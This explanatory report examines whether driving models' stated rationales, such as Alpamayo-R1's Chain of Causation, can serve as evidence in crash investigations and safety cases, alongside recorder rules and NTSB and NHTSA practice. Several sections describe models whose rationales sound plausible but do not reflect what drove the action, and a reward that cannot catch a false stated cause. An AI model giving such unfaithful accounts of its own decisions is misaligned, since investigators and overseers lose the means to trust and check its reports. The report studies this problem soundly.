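# Driving models' stated reasons as evidence in crash investigation and safety certification

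## What is a driving model's rationale, and why might it serve as evidence?

A driving model's rationale is natural-language text that gives a reason for the manoeuvre the model is planning. Only some self-driving systems produce one. The best documented are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and text and output both language and a trajectory, which is a series of timed positions planned for the car over the next few seconds.

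*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on one such model, gives an example of a rationale from an all-way stop. It says the car is "decelerating and stopping at the intersection due to the stop sign and oncoming traffic", and must yield because a black SUV and a white pickup truck are in the intersection. If the car had hit the pickup anyway and an investigator found that text in a log, the investigator would want to know whether the sign and the two vehicles made the model brake. The model also receives a record of the car's recent motion, and it may have braked because the car was already slowing, since a car that is slowing will probably continue to slow. The text could be the same in both cases. It is also imprecise, because it mentions oncoming traffic, while the reference label for the same scene has one vehicle coming from the left and the other from the right.

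In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes to determine their probable cause, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and looks for defects. Both can use data from an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of vehicle data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. Some cars have an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that can do all the driving, at least in set conditions. These cars may also have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which logs when the ADS was driving, what it did and, under newer rules, what it detected. A rationale would add a stated reason to these records.

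The people who decide whether a driving system is fit for the road work from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rationales might also serve as evidence there. As of December 2026, no regulator or investigator is known to have relied on a rationale to certify a system or investigate a crash, so support for using them comes from argument and experiment rather than precedent.

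### Why a stated reason is attractive

Older self-driving software splits the job into modules for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers define by hand the interfaces that pass information between them. A log from such a car can show that the perception module had located a pedestrian at the kerb and that the planning module had selected a yielding manoeuvre. End-to-end driving removes those interfaces and uses jointly trained neural networks to map raw sensor input to vehicle motion. Much of the industry has adopted this approach because it improves with more data.

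The drawback is that a person can read very little in this kind of network. According to *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), it has no explainable states or labels, and whatever it represents is spread across its activations. An investigator with the weights and the sensor data could run the network again, but could not find a rule about yielding to vehicles already in the intersection, because the network contains no such rule.

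Engineers have other tools, such as heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the output. Heat maps take training to interpret, and a bright patch over a traffic light shows that the region influenced the output but not how. A rationale is a sentence, such as "the car slowed because the light was red", that an investigator, a juror or a safety assessor can read without knowing how the network works. Its value as evidence depends on how the system produced it.

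### Three ways to produce a rationale

A separate explainer can write the text after the driving network has chosen its action. Kim and colleagues built an early system of this type. Their controller took the last four dashcam frames and the car's motion, and predicted acceleration and change of course. They trained it, froze it, and trained a second network to turn the video and the controller's outputs into a two-part sentence describing what the car is doing and why.

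In one version, the second network had its own attention map (a weighting over regions of the image), which was not tied to the controller's. Kim and colleagues called its output a "rationalization". In the other versions, the second network either used the controller's map or was trained with a penalty for differences between the two maps. They called the output of these versions an "introspective explanation". The text did not influence the driving in any version.

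Alternatively, one model can produce text and action in parallel, computing both from the same internal features, with neither feeding into the other. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025), slides from the car-parts supplier Valeo, has a broad category for models that jointly drive and explain. The slides first list "potential faithfulness issues" for the category, then in the closing table rate it high on interpretability and mark it "No" under faithful.

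In the last arrangement, the model writes its rationale first and then computes the trajectory conditioned on it. Alpamayo-R1 works this way. This arrangement looks the most promising of the three as evidence, because the text at least exists before the action it explains.

### Alpamayo-R1 step by step

The model takes camera frames and the car's motion history as input. In the published experiments, the frames come from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. A vision encoder turns each image into about 160 tokens, the units a language model processes.

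NVIDIA's vision-language model Cosmos-Reason then processes the image and motion tokens as one sequence and extends it, token by token, with a short text that NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. The all-way-stop rationale is an example.

A second, smaller network, the action expert, produces the trajectory. It starts with random noise and refines it in ten steps into 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the acceleration and curvature for a tenth of a second. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions over the next 6.4 seconds. The whole pass took 99 milliseconds in NVIDIA's on-road tests.

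This is a problem for an investigator because the action expert does not work from the text alone. It reads the language model's cache, the stored intermediate results for every token so far. The cache covers the images and the motion history as well as the rationale. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes the same design in the Alpamayo family, where the action tokens attend to the full cache in every layer.

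Write *o* for the camera and motion inputs, *r* for the rationale and *τ* for the trajectory. The model then factors its output as

p(r, τ | o) = p(r | o) × p(τ | o, r)

The second factor contains *o* as well as *r*, so training can arrive at p(τ | o, r) ≈ p(τ | o), where the text makes no difference to the path. The action expert's training loss does not discourage this, because it measures only how well the network reproduces the recorded driving. If images and motion history are enough for that, the text can go unused. A design with no bypass around the text would have to generate the path from the text alone, as p(τ | r), and a couple of sentences cannot specify the exact curvature of a lane.

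A transformer computes each token's cache entry from everything that came before it, so the entries for "stop sign" can hold details of the image that the words do not express. A trajectory could therefore depend heavily on those entries without depending on what the rationale means to a human reader.

Kim, Son and colleagues used 100 driving clips to estimate how much each unit of Alpamayo 1.5's language model contributes to writing the text and how much it contributes to the trajectory. The two rankings of units largely agree up to layer 21 and diverge in the later layers, where writing the text depends mostly on text tokens while the trajectory still draws on images, motion history and text. By this estimate, the text is one of several sources that contribute to the trajectory. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), however, concludes from experiments on several models that current driving VLAs generate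 their reasoning "in parallel with, rather than upstream of" the trajectory. If so, Alpamayo behaves like the side-by-side type even though it was designed as the text-first type.

On difficult scenes, however, an NVIDIA model fine-tuned on rationales and trajectories came closer to the recorded path than a version fine-tuned on trajectories alone. Its average error was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994, taking the best of six sampled paths. This is good evidence that training on rationales improves the model's driving, but weak evidence that the text produced at a given moment steers the car, because the training may simply have improved the image features used to produce both the text and the path.

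Motional, a robotaxi developer, has worked with MIT on a design that aims to prevent driving decisions from bypassing the stated reasons. In their Concept-Wrapper Network, the final decision stage acts only on human-readable concepts, such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle". These concepts are labels rather than free text, but Motional says they directly determine what the car does.

### Where the sentences come from

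Alpamayo-R1 learned to write rationales from the Chain of Causation dataset, which held 700,000 labelled video segments at the time of the paper. NVIDIA built the dataset because earlier ones described the causes of driving decisions poorly. Some labels were instructions to be cautious that named no action, and some listed sunny weather or wide roads as reasons. Others included events that had not happened yet, because the labeller had seen the whole clip.

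In the new procedure, a human labeller first looks at the two seconds before a decision and marks whatever might bear on it, such as a stopped car, a light or a cyclist. The labeller then sees the following six seconds and picks at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a closed list (yield, lane change and so on). The labeller writes the text last, using only causes marked in the first stage. Human-verified labels make up roughly a tenth of the data. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the automatic labels in a similar way, with the car's recorded trajectory as an extra input.

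This is careful work, but the "causation" in the name is an observer's inference about why the recorded car moved as it did, not a measurement of what causes Alpamayo's actions. Kim and colleagues had conceded the same about their own dataset of 26,228 annotations. Crowd workers watched dashcam video and explained the driver's actions as a driving instructor might. A model trained on such labels learns to write what an annotator would have written.

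The model also learns the annotators' conventions. Under NVIDIA's quality rules, annotators should favor the immediate cause over background conditions, so the label for a car third in line at a red light should mention the stopped car ahead but not the light. An investigator who did not know this might take the same omission in a rationale as a sign that the model had not detected the light.

NVIDIA acknowledges that training on these labels can produce a model that gives causes absent from the scene, or whose text contradicts its trajectory. It therefore added a round of reinforcement learning in which one of the rewards depends on whether the text and trajectory agree. A program extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text, compares it with the planned motion, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This catches text that describes a stop while the car accelerates, but it does not test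 whether the stated cause is the real one. If the text says the car is stopping for a pedestrian when the model was responding to a truck, the reward is still 1.

### Faithful and plausible

Describing that last case requires distinguishing faithful rationales from plausible ones. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the action, and plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

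Kim and colleagues give an example of a plausible explanation that doesn't seem to match what the controller used. A car slows down, and the controller's attention map covers the vehicle in front. One of the explainers tied to that map produces "because the car in front is moving slowly". Given the same video, the explainer that isn't tied to the map produces "because it's turning to the right". A passenger would accept either explanation, but judging by the attention map, only the first fits what the controller was using. Kim and colleagues warn that not every region an attention map highlights has a causal effect on the output.

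Three human judges also scored the explanations for each of 250 clips, and an explanation passed if at least two judges called it correct. The untied rationalizations passed 64.0% of the time, explanations that used the controller's own attention map 62.4%, and those with a looser tie 66.0%. The highest and lowest rates differ by only nine clips, which is too few to rank the three types. The judges passed the untied explanations about as often as the others, which suggests that an unfaithful rationale is hard to spot by reading it.

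An unfaithful rationale can still describe the road and the manoeuvre correctly. The pickup at the all-way stop was there and the car did slow down, but the model may have been responding to something else. Finding that out requires an intervention, such as altering the scene and observing what changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a case in which editing an image changed Alpamayo 1.5's rationale but left its trajectories about the same.

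### What developers say rationales are good for

NVIDIA makes the strongest claims, which concern certification. *LLM Info* (2026), its fact sheet on the Alpamayo family, says that the rationales make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". It offers them to safety engineers for arguments under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. NVIDIA again linked the rationales to that specification when it released the Alpamayo 2 Super model for commercial use in August 2026. *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* (2026), an NVIDIA marketing page, goes furthest, telling manufacturers who must meet safety certification requirements that rationales let engineers audit "exactly why an AI made a specific driving decision". The architecture does not support the word "exactly", because the action expert has full access to the images.

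None of these pages suggests using rationales to investigate crashes. The fact sheet comes closest when it lists, under safety validation, diagnosing whether a failure lay in perception, reasoning or action generation. A trade press article, The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud*, goes further and argues that regulators and courts will want to know why a car acted as it did, and that a car able to justify a swerve is easier to certify, audit and defend.

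Wayve, a British developer, made more modest claims for LINGO-1, its 2023 model for explaining driving in natural language, presenting it as a way to speed up development and build public trust. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, calls for an architecture that is functionally safe and can support "a robust behavioral safety case", but does not mention explanations when discussing that case.

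In the fact sheet, NVIDIA also describes the published Alpamayo models as cloud-side teachers that do not run in the vehicle. Developers use them to train smaller "student" models, which do the driving. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such students around late 2026 or early 2027. A student can learn from its teacher's outputs or internal features, but neither method guarantees that it will write its own rationales. If it does not, investigators will have no rationale from the moment of the crash. Someone could still feed the recorded video to the teacher afterwards and get a fluent explanation, but this would be one model's account of another model's driving, as with the separate explainers of 2018.

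### One crash, or every future trip

A rationale has to meet different requirements to explain a crash than to support a safety case. A crash investigator has one rationale, about one decision, from the software version the car was running at the time, and needs that rationale to be faithful. Even if tests had shown that the model's rationales were faithful nine times in ten, the one in the log could be unfaithful. Crashes also tend to happen in unusual scenes, where a rate measured on ordinary driving may not hold.

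A safety case makes a claim about future trips, so a single rationale provides almost no evidence for it, however faithful. An assessor would need to know how often rationales are faithful across the conditions in which the car will drive, and which part of the safety argument depends on them. Some unfaithful rationales may be tolerable if the developer knows roughly how many there are and where they cluster. Keeping these figures current may be harder, because NVIDIA released three generations of Alpamayo within eight months, and a rate measured on one generation may not hold for the next, or for a student model trained from it.

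## What do vehicle recorders store, and would any of them keep a rationale?

No regulator appears to require vehicle recorders to have a field for a rationale. A developer could still choose to store rationales, which would take up very little memory, but the data an investigator needs to check them takes up far more.

### What an event data recorder saves

The US rules for EDRs are in Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Manufacturers don't have to fit an EDR, but if they do, Part 563 specifies what it must save. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule that lengthens the recording period, estimates that 99.5% of cars and other light vehicles from model year 2021 have an EDR that complies with Part 563.

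The EDR is usually part of the airbag control module. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data in temporary memory and copies them to permanent memory when a crash triggers it. Part 563 lists 15 elements that every EDR must save, most of which describe the crash or the state of the belts and airbags. Only three describe the driving before the crash: speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on. If a manufacturer also saves engine speed, steering input, or the status of anti-lock braking or stability control, Part 563 sets the format for those data.

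Until now, recorders have had to store these readings for the last 5 seconds before a crash, at two samples a second. The 2024 rule raises this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, which increases the samples for each element from 11 to 201. NHTSA based the 20 seconds on a Virginia Tech study, which found that this would capture the driver's actions before the crash in 90% of the data. Intersection crashes need the longer recording because crossing an intersection takes a long time. For rear-end and road-departure crashes, 12.3 seconds would be enough.

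Manufacturers were supposed to comply from September 2027. They objected that the change would require more memory and bigger backup capacitors, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed it. The requirement now covers 25% of a manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles built in the year from 1 September 2028, 50% the next year, 75% the year after, and all those built from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers get another year. Investigators will still be working with five-second records well into the 2030s because older cars will remain on the road.

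None of these elements shows whether a person or a computer was driving. Several organisations asked NHTSA to add data on driver assistance and automated driving, and the NTSB told it that fully understanding crashes involving driver assistance would take more data than Part 563 requires. NHTSA agreed that extra elements might help but said they were outside the scope of the 2024 rule, though it may return to them later.

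The international counterpart is the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). It also covers 5 seconds at two samples a second, but its list of data items is much longer. It includes the status of automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane-departure warning and several kinds of automatic steering. Emergency braking can be recorded as actively warning, actively engaged, faulted, off or not active. "Actively engaged" would show an investigator that the car had started braking by itself, but not what it was braking for.

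Some of the older elements also assume a human driver. Regulation 160 defines the brake element by whether somebody pressed the pedal, so the recorder could log "off" while an automated system brakes sharply without moving the pedal. The speed readings would show the car slowing, but an investigator who looked only at the brake element would wrongly conclude that the car hadn't braked.

The regulation excludes audio and video from EDR data and also leaves out location, date and time. An EDR as the regulation defines it would therefore not store a rationale, and an investigator who found rationales in another log could not match them to the EDR data by clock time.

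### Why hitting a pedestrian may leave no record

Under Regulation 160, an EDR must save an event if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, either lengthwise or sideways, or if an airbag or another non-reversible restraint fires. Part 563 uses the same speed-change threshold. A collision with another car will often reach it, but a collision with a person usually won't, because a person weighs much less than a car.

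Suppose a 2,000 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and carries the person along with it. By conservation of momentum, the car loses

50 × 75 / (2,000 + 75) ≈ 1.8 km/h

Emergency braking at 1 g, about the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road, would reduce the speed by another 5.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds, for a total of 7.1 km/h, which is still below the threshold. A fatal collision can therefore leave no data in the EDR to download.

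Under Regulation 160, the recorder also triggers when the car activates a system that protects people outside it, such as a bonnet that pops up to cushion a pedestrian. But the regulation doesn't require cars to have such a system, and Part 563's definition of an event has no equivalent. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, give the same warning about pedestrians and cyclists and use it to argue for a separate recorder with more kinds of trigger. A developer that saved rationales only when the EDR triggered would lose them in these collisions too.

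### The first recorders for automated driving

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, introduced the DSSAD into international rules when it took effect in January 2021. Under that regulation, the DSSAD stores a list of timestamped entries, with no video or record of the traffic. It makes an entry when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure.

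Regulation 157 does require a "reason" for some entries, but the reason is a code from a short list. A request for the driver to take over might carry the code for a system failure or an unavailable driver. These codes record why control passed between the system and the driver, not why the car braked or steered. A code can also be more firmly linked to its cause than a rationale, which may only sound right, because the check that triggers the request can also write the log entry.

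The DSSAD also records when the EDR triggers, so investigators can line up the two records. The match is rough because Regulation 157's timestamps are in whole seconds. In one second, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres, and Alpamayo-R1, which takes 99 milliseconds per pass, could generate ten rationales.

Chen and Hynd worked on the next generation of DSSAD at TRL, a British transport research company, for the UK Department for Transport. Their team listed the data available in an automated car and asked collision investigators to sort it into "must haves" and "nice to haves". They then drafted a specification for each priority element and tested the set on invented incidents.

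Chen and Hynd's design keeps the status flags and adds time-series data around a triggering event. The flags show who was in control, which in Great Britain bears on whether the company behind the system is liable. They say the time series should answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?" Their method also checks for mismatches between what the system intended to do and what it did. The system's brake and steering commands would be enough to establish the intended action, such as stopping, without a record of the reason for it.

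Other recording schemes take the same approach. A data protocol from ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency, focuses on the outputs and outcomes of automated driving. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary recommended practice from the engineering society SAE, argues for recording on the grounds that the driving system "could be the only witness" of a collision. The practice covers common formats for data on how the system performed, whereas a human witness can also answer questions about why they acted.

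### The 2026 UN rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the text of a general regulation on automated driving, Regulation 185, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rulemaking. The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. A parallel global technical regulation is also meant for countries with other certification systems. Both rely heavily on safety cases and on reports from cars in service, and both have an annex on the DSSAD.

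The recording provisions cover four kinds of data:

- Status flags, with timestamps, for events such as switching the system on or off, leaving its permitted operating conditions and starting a fallback response.
- Time series around a trigger such as a collision, including the car's motion and sensor information.
- Detected objects, meaning the other road users and obstacles that the system registered.
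- Visual images, from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

The first two come from GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, which summarises the recommendations of the UN working group on recorders. The group settled its definitions for detected objects in February 2026. The draft annex left blank the field that shows whether the images are compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April correction that filled in "Mandatory". None of these descriptions mentions an element for the system's reason, or for its intention beyond the manoeuvres it starts.

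The images would help an investigator most. In the all-way stop example from the Alpamayo-R1 paper, they would show whether the white pickup was there, where it was and when it entered the intersection. A rationale that mentions the pickup would add nothing to those facts unless the images were unclear.

The detected objects are harder to interpret in an end-to-end system. Such a system has no separate perception module, so it may have no list of objects to save. The developer can fill the field by adding a second output that detects objects or by running a separate perception network beside the driving one. An entry for the pickup would then show that some part of the software had detected it, but not that the pickup affected the trajectory. A rationale that mentioned the pickup would have the same problem, and recording both wouldn't solve it.

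GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), notes from the working group's February session, lists fire-resistant storage as unresolved. The group also put off deciding what EDR requirements should apply to automated cars, because the EDR and the DSSAD overlap.

Draft guidance on the annex, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would require DSSAD data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, even if the manufacturer stores the data away from the vehicle. The requirement covers only DSSAD data, so it would not apply to rationales that a developer keeps in its own engineering logs.

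A second phase of rulemaking might add more elements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, Japan proposed additional elements on 30 January 2026, and the European Commission submitted a proposal on developing the second phase five days later. In September the UN working party on automated vehicles moved the recorder work into a new task force.

Then, in November, seven parties including China, the European Union and the United States asked for permission to prepare amendments to both regulations. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to China's rules, they planned at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029. The amendments could add a rationale element, but cars probably wouldn't have to record one until the end of the decade.

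### China's recorder

China already has a mandatory DSSAD standard, GB 44497-2024. *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, the consultation draft from China's industry ministry (MIIT), describes the approach in detail, but the final standard may use different figures.

In passenger cars, the recorder can save data from 15 seconds before an event to 5 seconds after it. The event can be a collision, for which the draft uses the trigger from China's EDR standard, or a risk of collision, which the recorder detects when the automated system requests a deceleration of more than 5 m/s² (hard braking). The second trigger captures near misses, and also collisions with pedestrians if the system braked hard for them. It would not fire if the system never detected the pedestrian and continued at the same speed, although an investigator would particularly want a record of that failure.

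The draft requires the recorder to save what the system requested as well as how the car responded. These requests are about as close as the draft gets to recording an intention. Four times a second, the recorder must save at least one measure of the requested steering, such as the angle or curvature, and at least one measure of the requested speed, braking or drive. If the log shows a request for hard braking and the car didn't slow, the fault probably lies in the brakes or in the connection to them. If it shows no request, the fault lies earlier, in the software or the sensors.

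The recorder must also be able to save the type, position and relative speed of up to nine objects, ten times a second. It records only the most probable type, so if the system gave an object a 51% chance of being a bicycle and a 49% chance of being a pedestrian, the log would contain only "bicycle". It saves four road images a second, each at least 0.9 megapixels if the camera covers only the view ahead.

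The draft has no field for recording a reason. Its event codes include a request to take over, a minimal-risk manoeuvre and a severe failure, but it lacks the explanatory codes in Regulation 157.

### Proposals to record decisions

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously save sensor data and relevant internal status. They argued that without one, investigators would struggle to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident.

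"Internal status" can include a decision and the grounds for it. In a robot that follows explicit rules, the recorder could save the rule that fired, and that rule would be the reason for the action. An end-to-end network has only its activations, which nobody can read, and possibly a rationale. A recorder could store the rationale as internal status too, but this would not establish that the rationale was the reason for the action.

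IEEE 7001, a voluntary 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to addressing this. It sets graded levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators. It counts information as transparent only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour and in a form the audience can understand. A rationale is easy to understand, but it is relevant to the causes only if it is faithful, so a developer could not satisfy the standard just by adding a text field to a log.

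A useful rationale field would at least have to record how the system produced the text. A sentence that the driving model wrote before it generated its trajectory may look the same in a log as one that a separate explainer wrote after the fact, but an investigator should treat them differently.

### How much memory a rationale needs

The all-way-stop rationale is a little under 200 characters long, so a rationale with its timestamp would take about 200 bytes. If the car saved one four times a second over the 14 seconds that the UN rules set for images, it would store 56 rationales, or 11,200 bytes. The table compares this with other data for the same 14 seconds. The picture sizes are assumptions, and real sizes would vary with the scene and the camera.

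| Data | Assumptions | Size for 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales | 200 bytes, 4 a second | 11 kB |
| Planned trajectories | 64 pairs of 4-byte numbers, 4 a second | 29 kB |
| Compressed road images | 0.9 megapixels, 180 kB each, 4 a second | 10 MB |
| Uncompressed camera input | Two 2-megapixel cameras, 3 bytes per pixel, 10 frames a second | 1.7 GB |

The rationales take up about one nine-hundredth as much space as the compressed images. Any recorder that can hold the images can also hold the rationales, even at ten a second, and the planned trajectories. The trajectories are worth storing because without them nobody can check whether a rationale matched the plan.

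An EDR is a much worse place for rationales than a DSSAD or a developer's own log that saves text as the car drives. NHTSA cites a typical figure of 929 bytes for a whole crash event, including 77 for pre-crash readings, so one rationale would need more than twice the space of all the pre-crash data. General Motors told the agency that recording its 46 pre-crash elements for 20 seconds would take 8,260 bytes per event, up from about 720, and that none of its current designs could do it without changes. The EDR may also have to finish saving on the charge in its capacitors after the crash has cut off the battery.

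### What replay needs

Replay means running the same model version again on an incident's recorded inputs, either unchanged or with one thing altered. It lets an investigator test a rationale instead of just reading it. But it needs much more data than the rationale itself, and the recorder rules require only some of that data to be stored.

The developer has to keep the exact model, including the weights, the code that crops and shrinks the camera images, the camera calibration and the number format that the car's computer used. The hardware can matter too, because computers round their intermediate results, and two chips that add the same numbers in a different order may get slightly different totals. This usually has no visible effect, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and all the later words depend on that choice.

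Regulation 157 requires each DSSAD entry to be traceable to the software in the car at the time. The Chinese draft would require the version of the recorder's software but not the version of the driving model. A version number is useful only if the developer still has the model it refers to. Alpamayo has had three generations in eight months, so a developer could easily have replaced its model several times before an investigation finished.

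Replay also needs the model's full inputs, which for Alpamayo-R1 are the frames from both cameras and the record of the car's recent motion. A recorder could meet the minimum in the Chinese draft by saving four wide-angle frames a second and nothing from the telephoto camera. Investigators could watch the crash in that footage but could not rerun the model on it. Compression is also a problem because it changes pixels that the network used. Developers could save space by storing the images after the software has shrunk them for the network. An investigator could then rerun the network but could not check whether the shrinking had removed a distant pedestrian.

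The action expert starts from random noise, so the same model can plan different trajectories from the same inputs. To reproduce the logged path, an investigator needs either the random seed, which is the number that determines the noise, or the noise itself, which takes 512 bytes for 64 pairs of numbers. If neither was saved, the investigator can still run the model a thousand times and see how often it plans the same manoeuvre, but can't confirm that a particular run matches what happened in the car. If the system picks words at random, it also needs to save a seed for the text.

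Each rationale also needs a precise timestamp and links to the frames it came from and the trajectory that followed. During one 99-millisecond pass of the model, a car at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres, and a pedestrian can step out from behind a van. If the log mistakenly pairs it with the next set of frames, a rationale that correctly mentions no pedestrian could look like a failure to detect one.

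The last problem is tampering, which is worse for rationales than for speed readings. A faked speed trace has to agree with the tyre marks and the damage. A rationale is much easier to fake, because anyone with the model and the video can generate new ones until a favourable one appears, and it will read just like the original. The Chinese draft requires recorders to guard against alteration, deletion and forgery, and to detect and log any breach. In comments on NHTSA's 2026 rule, the vehicular technology group of the engineering body IEEE asked for encrypted keys to protect EDR data from outsiders using the car's diagnostic port.

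The car would have to digitally sign each rationale as it wrote it, together with the trajectory and a hash of the inputs. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer should also give an outside body a hash of the model's weights at release. Otherwise investigators would have only the developer's word that the model in the replay was the one in the car.

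## How do the NTSB and NHTSA find out why an automated car acted as it did?

Investigators have so far explained the behaviour of automated cars from sensor logs, video, pedal readings and design documents, without rationales but with much help from the companies that built the cars. Their cases still help in judging how much a rationale would be worth as evidence, because each required someone to work out why a car moved as it did, and in several the evidence included people's statements.

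### Two agencies with different jobs

According to its letter to Ford (NTSB, 2026), the NTSB is an independent agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, but only "significant events" on the roads. It determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent a repeat, but it is not a regulator, and nobody has to follow its recommendations. A federal statute keeps its reports out of damages suits. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a final report usually takes 12 to 24 months, and that the NTSB tracks whether each recipient has responded to its recommendations and whether the response is satisfactory.

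NHTSA looks for defects and can order recalls. Federal law lets it require any person to file reports or answer specific questions. A company that doesn't answer fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

A NHTSA defect investigation usually concerns a whole fleet, but it can start from a single media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened one such investigation, cites only a report about a robotaxi in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened. It set out to learn how Waymo had designed the system to comply with school-bus laws and whether the system could follow them.

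NHTSA can upgrade a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall, and can later open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked. It also runs "special crash" investigations of individual crashes. Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), an Associated Press story, counts 46 such investigations in the past decade involving Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance technology.

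The NTSB would mostly care about the few rationales logged in the seconds before a crash, while NHTSA could demand every rationale that a fleet had logged near a stopped school bus and count how often one mentioned the bus as the car drove past it. That count would be a useful lead even if many of the rationales were unfaithful, because a car that logs "stopping for the school bus" and keeps going has a fault somewhere.

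### Why the NTSB needs the manufacturer

The NTSB names organisations with relevant knowledge as parties to an investigation. Parties help establish the facts, while the NTSB analyses them and decides the probable cause. In the Tempe investigation, for example, the *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists Uber's head of system safety as a member of the group, under an NTSB chairman. Tesla and Waymo are parties to the investigations of their own cars.

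The arrangement lets a company with a lot at stake take part in the investigation, but the NTSB often can't read the data without the company's help. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, which means it steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises.

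The EDRs in both cars saved everything that Part 563 requires, but the rule doesn't require a record of whether BlueCruise was engaged. Ford's modules held that information, but investigators needed Ford to extract it, and Ford had to get a special tool from the supplier of its driver-monitoring system. The NTSB says it could not even have established that BlueCruise was engaged without Ford's help.

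The data also had large gaps. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police photographs and body-camera footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so it still had some power. The NTSB never found out why the module had failed. In Philadelphia, the module worked, but Ford had designed it to save only low-resolution images and 2 seconds of data from before the crash. If Ford had stored rationales in the same module, investigators would have had none from San Antonio and only those from the last 2 seconds before the Philadelphia crash.

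In the Philadelphia investigation, the NTSB also tested a log entry that it doubted. The driver-monitoring system had recorded the driver looking towards the windshield for the last 5 seconds, but a single image from the cabin camera showed her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a volunteer sit in the same model of car, copy her posture, and look at a phone held where she had held the object. The system consistently logged his gaze as "Front Windshield".

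So the original entry correctly recorded the system's classification, but it could not show that the driver was watching the road. Reading the log more closely would not have revealed this limit, so investigators had to recreate the scene and vary what the volunteer looked at. Replaying the recorded inputs through the model would be the equivalent test for a stated rationale, but investigators would currently have to get both the inputs and the model from the manufacturer.

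### What companies must report

NHTSA learns of many crashes through a standing order first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For cars with an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Less serious ADS crashes go into monthly reports if they cause more than $1,000 of property damage, or if the ADS car hit something or was the only vehicle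 involved.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, says the agency will keep the order as it is for now and plans to turn it into a regulation. The order names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 9,600 initial and updated reports a year. Some commenters asked for independent verification of the reports, but NHTSA declined, saying verification would delay the reports and that it can investigate further when necessary. It also said that requirements such as cryptographic audit ledgers were outside the scope of a reporting scheme. A requirement for signed rationales would therefore have to come from another rule.

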